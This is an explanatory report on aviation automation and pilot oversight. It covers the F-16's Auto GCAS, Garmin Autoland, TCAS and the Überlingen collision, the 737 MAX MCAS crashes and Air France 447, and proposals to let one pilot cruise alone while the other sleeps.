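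The pilot can overrule the computer. The requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) let the pilot switch the system off, interrupt a recovery, or start one by hand. Starting one by hand helps a pilot who is awake but disoriented. A pilot who wakes up during a recovery can pull harder than 5 G. These overrides reduce protection only slightly, because an unconscious pilot cannot use them. However, a disoriented pilot who feels sure that the aircraft is level might interrupt a correct recovery.

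### Why warnings were not enough

Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had carried six manual warning systems, but that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Pilots who had passed out could not respond to an alarm, and the rest got so many early alarms that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

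Better timing would not have solved this, because a warning early enough to help a disoriented pilot would also sound when an alert pilot has the dive under control. A warning has to leave the pilot time to notice it, understand it and move the stick. Burns's team found that pilots diving at the ground on purpose pull up with about 1.5 seconds to spare. The disoriented pilots in the 1951 experiment needed about that long just to begin moving a control.

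Warnings work better for crews who are awake and have more time to react. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) credits the ground-proximity warnings carried by airliners with a remarkable reduction in accidents, though the pilot still has to act on them.

### Why preventing crashes comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argue that avoiding nuisance activations should rank above recovering the aircraft. A needless 5-G pull-up can ruin an attack or send a jet into another in its formation, and it gives pilots a reason to turn the system off.

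Suppose a cautious version would prevent 98 percent of crashes, but pilots find it so annoying that they switch it off for half of their risky flying. It would then prevent only 49 percent. A version that waits longer to act might prevent only 90 percent, but if pilots always left it on, it would save almost twice as many people.

The designers of Auto GCAS based its threshold on when test pilots would pull up themselves. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the pilots flew at terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The nuisance budget is the time between that limit and the last moment at which the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. According to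 Burns, the designers set Auto GCAS to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before that last moment, well after the pilots' limit of 1.5 seconds.

This threshold also removes the need for a sensor to detect whether the pilot is conscious, because a pilot who was awake and saw the ground coming would already have pulled up. Automatic emergency braking in cars relies on similar reasoning when it waits for a driver to brake or swerve. But waiting leaves little room for error. An aircraft losing 800 feet a second falls 200 feet in a quarter of a second, so a small error in the map or the aircraft's position could use up the whole margin.

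Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. Pilots could also anticipate an activation because two arrowheads on their display move toward each other beforehand. The researchers worried that pilots might use these arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before, which would offset some of the safety the system adds.

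### One save, second by second

On May 5, 2016, a foreign student pilot with the call sign Ocho was practicing combat maneuvers in an F-16 over the American Southwest, with an instructor in another. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* gives the altitudes and speeds from the cockpit recording. The fourth time in the table is an estimate based on the rate of descent.

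| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ocho rolls, pulls about 8.3 G and passes out. The jet is at just over 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. |
| 22 seconds | The nose points almost 50 degrees below the horizon and the jet is going supersonic. As it passes 12,320 feet, the instructor radios "Two, recover!" |
| 24 seconds | The instructor calls again. |
| About 26 seconds | At 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS takes control and starts the recovery. |
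| A few seconds later | Ocho wakes and pulls back on the stick, adding to the pull. The jet levels out at about 4,370 feet above sea level. |

Ocho told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that his vision usually narrows gradually under high G, but this time he had no warning. He woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, and then saw the ground. The instructor could not tell at first whether Ocho or the computer had pulled the jet up. He told Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, that they worked it out from the recording after landing.

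### Counting the saves

To call an event a save, investigators have to show that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. They can compare when the pilot moved the stick with the last moment a recovery was possible. In 2020, two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada, woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*) that the pilots' own actions would have come too late.

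This is convincing when the pilot was unconscious. It is less certain when the pilot was awake but distracted, because if the system activated with 0.8 seconds left, the pilot might still have reacted in that time. Public accounts of the saves also give little detail, and Air Force Magazine's figures for the first one, in 2014, conflict. It gives the recovery height as just over 500 feet in one place and 1,680 feet in another.

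Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force expected to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

The share of ground collisions that Auto GCAS prevents is harder to establish. Doby relayed a prediction of 90 percent in 2014, and the laboratory's page gives 98 percent. Lyons and colleagues describe 98 percent as the share of past accidents that the designers meant the system to prevent, so it does not come from experience in service. Measuring the share would require counts of crashes and hours flown, with and without the system. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had already halted the program once,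 in the 1990s, on the basis of accident data, and that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the data in 2003, found that they left out flying hours. Shapiro writes that when Mapes added the hours, he found that most fighter deaths came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

Flight testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, which gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 550 would fail under the same conditions.

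The Air Force has lost at least one equipped F-16 because those conditions did not hold. On May 6, 2023, a jet took off into thick cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea and lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds later. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the fault made the main horizon display wrong without any failure warning. The same fault disabled Auto GCAS and the recovery that a pilot can start by hand. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover, and ejected at 710 feet with minor injuries.

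The designers had chosen to accept this gap. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if equipment it depends on has failed, because a computer without a horizon reference could roll a healthy aircraft into the ground. A separate power supply and separate sensors might close the gap without that risk, but they would add weight and cost money.

Air forces are still adding this kind of protection to their jets. In December 2026, Israel's defense ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *A Deal Worth Tens of Millions of Dollars*.

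### Garmin Autoland and two conscious pilots

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 2020, does much more than pull an aircraft up. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a set time or the cabin loses pressure.

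Garmin built Autoland for small aircraft whose pilots could no longer fly. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that such a flight has little chance of ending well without help. Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners, which have two or three copies of critical equipment. The lower requirement made Autoland affordable for many more aircraft.

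The argument depends on who would otherwise be flying. Suppose Autoland crashes once in 100 emergency landings. If the pilots are unconscious and would certainly crash, it saves 99 flights out of 100. But if two alert pilots would crash only once in 1,000, leaving the landing to Autoland makes a crash ten times as likely.

On December 20, 2025, Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency, with two alert pilots aboard. Their Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, without passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The pilots left Autoland on and watched it land the plane.

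AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the operator's reasons for leaving Autoland on: the aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains, nobody knew why it had lost pressure, and the pilots could not keep some of the automatic functions and cancel the rest. The pilots said they were ready to take over if Autoland failed. Their choice was reasonable under that workload, but Garmin had not designed the system for pilots to supervise. They apparently could not change radio frequency without canceling Autoland. The flight manual also does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would need to know.

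Three days later, Sweeney and Ali (2025) reported in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* that the FAA was investigating and that the National Transportation Safety Board was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. The FAA told The Air Current that it had certified Autoland for emergencies in which pilots cannot operate the aircraft, but that it accepts the use of emergency systems to avert serious incidents. It said its findings might lead to new training and procedures. Garmin said it would learn from each activation.

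The false radio message shows how hard it is to infer a pilot's condition from cabin pressure or inactivity. Airlines would face the same problem if they let one pilot sleep during the cruise. Auto GCAS avoids it by waiting to act until a crash is imminent, when the jet must pull up whatever the pilot's condition.

### When the computer and the controller disagree

Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their replies to its radio signals and tells pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such systems as a supplement to air traffic control that needs no equipment on the ground. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS is a form of computer assistance because the pilots still fly the maneuver.

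On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his collision-warning system. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the planes collided and told the Tupolev to descend.

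Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller could not see these instructions and repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people died.

Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Under TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Mixing the two was deadly because TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two crews without taking the controller's instructions into account.

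The crews had no clear rule for conflicts between TCAS and a controller. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control priority, while other guidance favored TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after similarly conflicting instructions, and about 100 people were injured. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the risk of collision has passed.

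Under the rule, pilots still fly the aircraft but have little choice about which way to go. That is sensible when two crews have seconds to make compatible decisions and cannot consult each other. But in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, pilots departed from a modified TCAS's commands 40 percent of the time and lost safe separation more often when they did. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS maneuver itself, though pilots can disconnect it.

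## Two airliner accidents: Boeing's MCAS and Air France 447

In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. In 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 switched itself off. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. The Boeing accidents seem to show that computers have too much control, while the Air France accident seems to show that pilots do.

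### What MCAS was for

Pilots raise and lower an airliner's nose with the control column. It moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the back edge of the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing on the tail. To avoid constantly pushing or pulling the column, pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer with an electric motor, which they control with thumb switches. If the stabilizer tilts too far, the elevators cannot counteract it.

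Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in tight turns and close to a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. A column that gets heavier as the angle of attack increases discourages pilots from pulling too far. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the wing panels that pilots extend for takeoff and landing, were retracted.

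MCAS tilted the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Boeing first designed MCAS for faster flight and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators of the first crash, KNKT, describes two flight-control computers that alternated between flights, each using the sensor on its own side. If the sensor in use wrongly gave a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, even if the other sensor was working correctly.

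Pilots could stop MCAS with their thumb switches, but it started again five seconds after they let go if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Each time, it could tilt the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees further nose-down. A pilot could keep flying by fully reversing every movement, but if the pilot took back only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four rounds. Pulling the control column back normally stops a 737's stabilizer from tilting nose-down, but Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

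### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and immediately counter it with the column and the thumb switches. If the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and cut power to its motor with two switches between the seats. Boeing assumed they would respond in three seconds, a figure that Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, traces to FAA guidance.

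Boeing tested the danger with pilots in a simulator, moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the test left out the sensor failure that would cause such a movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also distorts the calculated airspeed and altitude and sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. A real crew would have to notice the stabilizer problem among several alarms that pointed to other problems.

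The assumption about pilots also affected the choice of sensors. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning that the activation could add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. If Boeing had assumed slower responses and rated the activation "catastrophic", it could not have relied on one sensor, because under the FAA's fail-safe principle no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

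Boeing did not cover MCAS in its pilot manuals or training. It had intended every 737 MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered this mistake after the aircraft entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in the next display software update.

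### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the stick shaker started at takeoff and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot riding in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut power to the stabilizer motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

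The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but left out the stick shaker and the stabilizer. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the faults in the log and released the aircraft.

The next morning a different crew took off with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed. About two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain began to trim the nose back up 11 seconds after the push started. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes. They then retracted them, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why.

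Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and mostly kept the stabilizer at around 5 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and read it out, which was a reasonable response to the alerts but could not stop MCAS. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the captain then asked the first officer to take over.

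| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS trims nose-down for | First officer trims nose-up for | Lowest stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units |

The recording stopped after 60 seconds. By then the first officer had been pulling with more than 90 pounds of force. KNKT noted that his training records showed earlier difficulty handling the aircraft. But in its account of the handover, the captain did not explain how much he had been trimming, and neither pilot had worked out what was wrong.

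### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of failure to the flight manual. Pilots were to cut the power to the stabilizer motor and leave it off. The FAA had concluded from the flight to Jakarta that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it, but that was only one crew, and it had a third pilot in the cockpit.

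On March 10, 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. According to the Ethiopian investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 once the flaps were up. The captain began trimming back 14 seconds after MCAS started, but for only two seconds. MCAS activated again, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds. The first officer suggested cutting power to the electric trim, and the crew did so 38 seconds after the first activation.

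This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer at 2.3 units. The switches also cut off the pilots' own electric trim, so they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried and said it was not working. The engines had stayed close to takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying at about 340 knots. The wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases.

The crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. They then apparently switched the power back on and trimmed briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. The recording stopped 23 seconds after that, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon. All 157 people aboard died.

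Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarizes the Ethiopian conclusion that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played a greater role than the design.

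The crew had the procedure from November, and less engine power would have made the wheel easier to turn. But the design left little room for ordinary mistakes. To survive, the crew had to pick the right problem out of several false alarms, trim the aircraft before cutting power to the trim motor, and keep their speed down, all within about a minute.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Boeing then changed the design and the procedures, and each change addressed an assumption that had failed. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

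| Assumption that failed | Change |
|---|---|
| One angle-of-attack sensor is enough. | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act on readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees. |
| Pilots will fully reverse each movement, so MCAS can safely start again. | MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. |
| Pilots can always hold the nose up with the column. | MCAS stops before the stabilizer can overpower the elevators. |
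| Pilots will recognize the problem and respond correctly. | Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures, and pilots train for MCAS failures in a simulator. |
| Pilots will see a message if the sensors disagree. | The message works on every 737 MAX. |
| Pilots will react in time to other computer faults that move the stabilizer. | The two flight-control computers check each other and shut down false commands. |
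| Maintenance will catch a badly calibrated sensor. | Repair shops make a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors before each aircraft returned to service. |

The biggest change was that the FAA no longer accepted a design in which safe flight depended on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. With the new limits, even a pilot who takes as long as the Lion Air and Ethiopian captains did should be able to control the aircraft.

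Two sensors are too few for the voting that reactors use, because when they disagree, a computer cannot determine which is wrong. The new software therefore turns MCAS off in that case. This has little downside, because the aircraft handles normally without MCAS in ordinary flight.

### Air France 447

The A330's automatic systems also switched off when they lost reliable data, but with a very different result. On the night of June 1, 2009, Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three, but ice can block them all at once.

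Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had weaknesses. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the European regulator had studied earlier cases of icing and decided not to make replacement mandatory.

According to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m. Universal Time. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. The aircraft had been flying steadily a moment earlier, so the crew could have kept it flying by leaving the engine power and the angle of the nose about where they were.

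The copilot at the controls pulled back on his sidestick instead. A stall warning sounded briefly, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. When the other copilot told him to go down, he reduced the climb but did not stop it.

After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot selected full power and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. In response to his pulling, the automatic trim tilted the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, where it stayed until the end of the flight. The airspeed readings had recovered from the ice by about this time, but neither copilot recognized the stall. AVweb notes that they never mentioned the warning, although it sounded for 54 seconds.

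The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It was moving forward so slowly that the measured airspeed had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and they could not produce a stall warning without them.

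About half a minute later the copilot lowered the nose a little. This was correct, but it raised the measured airspeed, which made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. He may have concluded from this that he was making things worse, though nobody can know. The flight director, a pair of guide bars on the pilots' displays, also disappeared and came back several times, and at times the bars indicated that the pilots should raise the nose.

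The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes BEA's finding that the crew made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". BEA also found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. It recommended changes to training and, as Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports, a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

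### Too much automation or too little

MCAS is a good example of too much automation. Without it, the pilots on both flights would have had false alarms but a controllable aircraft. Automation may also have contributed to the loss of Air France 447, because pilots who cruise on autopilot get little practice at flying by hand, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies. But the BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar Airbus A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and none of those crews lost control. Those crews flew with much the same automation, so automation cannot be the whole explanation.

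Air France 447 also supports the case for more automation, because a computer that held the power and nose angle steady for a minute would probably have saved the aircraft. More automation would have helped on the 737 MAX too. The sensors disagreed by 21 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other, so the comparison Boeing later added would have kept MCAS from activating on either. Boeing's fix added software but gave it less power over the aircraft. The amount of automation therefore explains little about what went wrong.

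How the computers used their sensors explains more. MCAS acted on a reading that a second sensor contradicted. The A330's computers were right to stop using the airspeed readings while the probes were blocked. But they later rejected angle-of-attack readings that showed a severe stall, because the airspeed was lower than the designers had thought possible in flight. A sensor check can therefore be too lax or too strict, and designers have to test it in the extreme conditions where pilots most need the data.

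Both aircraft also had computers that could move the stabilizer far enough to endanger the aircraft. MCAS moved it against the pilots' wishes, while the A330's automatic trim moved it in response to the copilot's commands. Boeing has since limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer. A similar limit on the A330's trim during a stall warning would have made recovery easier, although the copilot would still have had to stop pulling back on the sidestick.

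The pilots of both aircraft also took over in difficult conditions. On the 737 MAX, they could not shut off MCAS without losing their own electric trim. The A330's crew suddenly had to fly by hand at night, without the usual protection against a stall. The NTSB compares the accidents because in all of them several alerts came at once and none indicated what the crew should do first.

The new MCAS can safely switch itself off because the pilots are already flying and don't need it. When an autopilot switches itself off, however, the pilots have to take over. Designers who rely on that takeover have to show that the crew can manage it with the alarms sounding, which neither Boeing's simulator test nor the Air France copilots' training had covered.

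### How much credit automation deserves

These accidents happened while flying was becoming much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of 39, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

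Automation became common over the same decades, but so did many other improvements. Engines became more reliable, and radar gave controllers and pilots a better view of traffic and storms. Airlines trained crews for emergencies in simulators and taught them to question each other's decisions. Ground-proximity warnings and TCAS also helped, but these computer systems assist pilots rather than control the aircraft. Some improvements needed no new equipment, such as the TCAS rule that followed the Überlingen collision.

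The credit is hard to divide even in principle. Suppose automation makes flying 3 times safer and everything else makes it 13 times safer, which together produce the 39-fold improvement. Out of every 100 deaths at the old rate, about 97 no longer happen. If automation had come first, it would have prevented about 67 of them and the other improvements about 31. If the other improvements had come first, they would have prevented about 92 and automation about 5. Both calculations are correct, so giving automation a certain share of the credit means little without saying what else was already in place.

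Comparing older and newer aircraft is more informative. Airbus reports that jets with protections like the A330's have had far fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the generation before them. This is good evidence that the protections help, because they act directly against that kind of accident. But Airbus sells these jets, and some of the improvement may come from their newer engines and displays, or from better pilot training at airlines that can afford new aircraft.

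Automation has very probably saved many more airline passengers than it has killed, but nobody has measured the difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from flights with at least two pilots, who corrected an unknown number of computer failures.

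## Whether an airliner can cruise with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Each solo period would last about 120 to 150 minutes, and both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). A later step, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would leave only one pilot on board.

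European rules require at least two pilots on a jet airliner. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth so that some can sleep while two stay in the cockpit. The proposal to cruise with one pilot awake aims to reduce the number of pilots on these flights. Pilots already fly alone for short periods under a practice called controlled rest, which lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. That pilot must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. The proposed periods would be about three times as long, and airlines would plan them in advance.

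The manufacturers argue that airliners are already automated enough to cruise with one pilot awake, and they offer to add equipment, procedures and training. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) explains that the autopilot would have to keep working through failures that disconnect an ordinary one, as blocked airspeed probes did on Air France 447. Airbus claims to have such an autopilot. It also has systems that start an emergency descent if the cabin loses pressure and that steer away from other aircraft. The manufacturers say they will add a monitor that detects when the lone pilot is unfit to fly.

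### Equivalent level of safety

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires an equivalent level of safety, meaning that flights with one pilot awake must be at least as safe overall as today's flights with two. The Dutch aerospace center NLR led a study with its German counterpart, DLR, on whether they would be. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results.

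Zon and Roelen described what two pilots do during a normal flight, then considered what would change in 25 situations, including a planned handover, a fuel leak and a hijacking, if one pilot were asleep. In a fuel leak, for example, the pilots have to work out where the fuel is escaping, and a mistake could make things worse, so normally each checks the other's reasoning. Zon and Roelen concluded that a lone pilot would need some other check to be equally safe, and looked for a system or procedure that could provide it.

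This method shows which of the second pilot's jobs nobody has replaced, but it doesn't give an accident rate. Its results also depend on the crew chosen for comparison. Zon and Roelen compared one pilot awake with two, and assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit from the proposal. If regulators instead let two pilots make flights that now need three, the fair comparison would be with a crew of three, which can rest one pilot and still have two awake.

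### When the lone pilot falls ill

*Incapacitation* covers anything that leaves a pilot unfit to fly safely, from a heart attack to severe fatigue. A second pilot has been a good safeguard against it. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. But those pilots had no colleague to wake, and their aircraft probably had much less automation than a modern airliner.

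The pilots' union ALPA warns in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) that a sudden loss of consciousness during the cruise might be catastrophic if nobody wakes the sleeping pilot in time. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends mainly on the autopilot. Roelen and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation at no more than about one in a million per hour for pilots aged 55 to 64, and lower for younger ones. Suppose the sleeping pilot needs 40 minutes to arrive and become fully alert, and an emergency the autopilot cannot handle arises once in 100,000 flight hours. Such an emergency would then occur in the 40 minutes after an incapacitation about once in 150 billion flight hours. Regulators commonly accept a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system once in a billion hours, so this risk would be within that limit even if the emergencies were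 100 times as frequent.

The calculation fails if one event causes both problems. When a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Zon and Roelen could not say whether this is feasible. An automatic descent would help, because it would bring the aircraft down to breathable air even if both pilots had passed out.

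Partial incapacitation is harder to deal with than total incapacitation, because the pilot may keep making decisions. It also appears to be far more common. In late 2023, researchers surveyed European pilots through airlines and unions and analyzed 6,300 of the 6,645 complete responses. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific kind of incapacitation or impairment, 39 percent mentioned fatigue and 28 percent mentioned stomach illness. Many had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

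Roelen and van Droogenbroeck calculate from the survey that pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. This average is probably too high for a typical pilot, because the survey did not define the term, pilots with strong feelings about fatigue may have been more likely to answer, and at least one answer amounted to 160 cases a year. But even a tenth of that rate would be hundreds of times the rate of in-flight medical incapacitation, which is at most 0.45 per million hours.

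### What a colleague notices

Pilots learn to watch each other, and should suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. The pilots in the survey had also noticed closed eyes, yawning, pale skin and odd decisions. A pilot who notices such a sign can ask a question and judge the answer.

Zon and Roelen want any replacement for the second pilot to detect incapacitation as quickly as a colleague does, in about 90 seconds on average. That figure comes from a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, in which detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. This is weak evidence for such an important standard, because cockpits have changed since 1971 and a tired colleague in the eighth hour of a night flight may take longer.

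Several kinds of monitor already exist, but Roelen and colleagues found none that can detect every form of incapacitation.

- Cameras can measure how often and how long the eyes close. Sunglasses and changing light interfere with them.
- Electrodes can measure heart or brain activity. Many pilots would refuse to wear them, and European privacy law restricts the use of medical data.
- A computer can raise an alarm when the pilot has not touched any controls for some time. Boeing already offers this, but a healthy pilot may have little to do for long periods in the cruise, so the alarm has to wait.
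- The pilot can press a button at regular intervals, as train drivers do. Drivers can learn to do this without thinking, and the weight of an unconscious driver's foot can hold down a pedal.
- Cabin crew can look in every 15 minutes or so. They may arrive too late or miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Combining these methods would catch more cases, but it could also add false alarms. If a monitor gave one false alarm for every 20 hours that a pilot flew alone, it would interrupt one 150-minute segment in eight. Garmin's Autoland has already broadcast that two alert pilots were incapacitated. A less sensitive monitor would give fewer false alarms but miss more of the subtle cases.

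### Waking up to an engine fire

People are often groggy and slow to think just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen cite research in which it lasted up to 35 minutes. They also warn that people judge their own grogginess badly and may think they are fit to fly when they are not.

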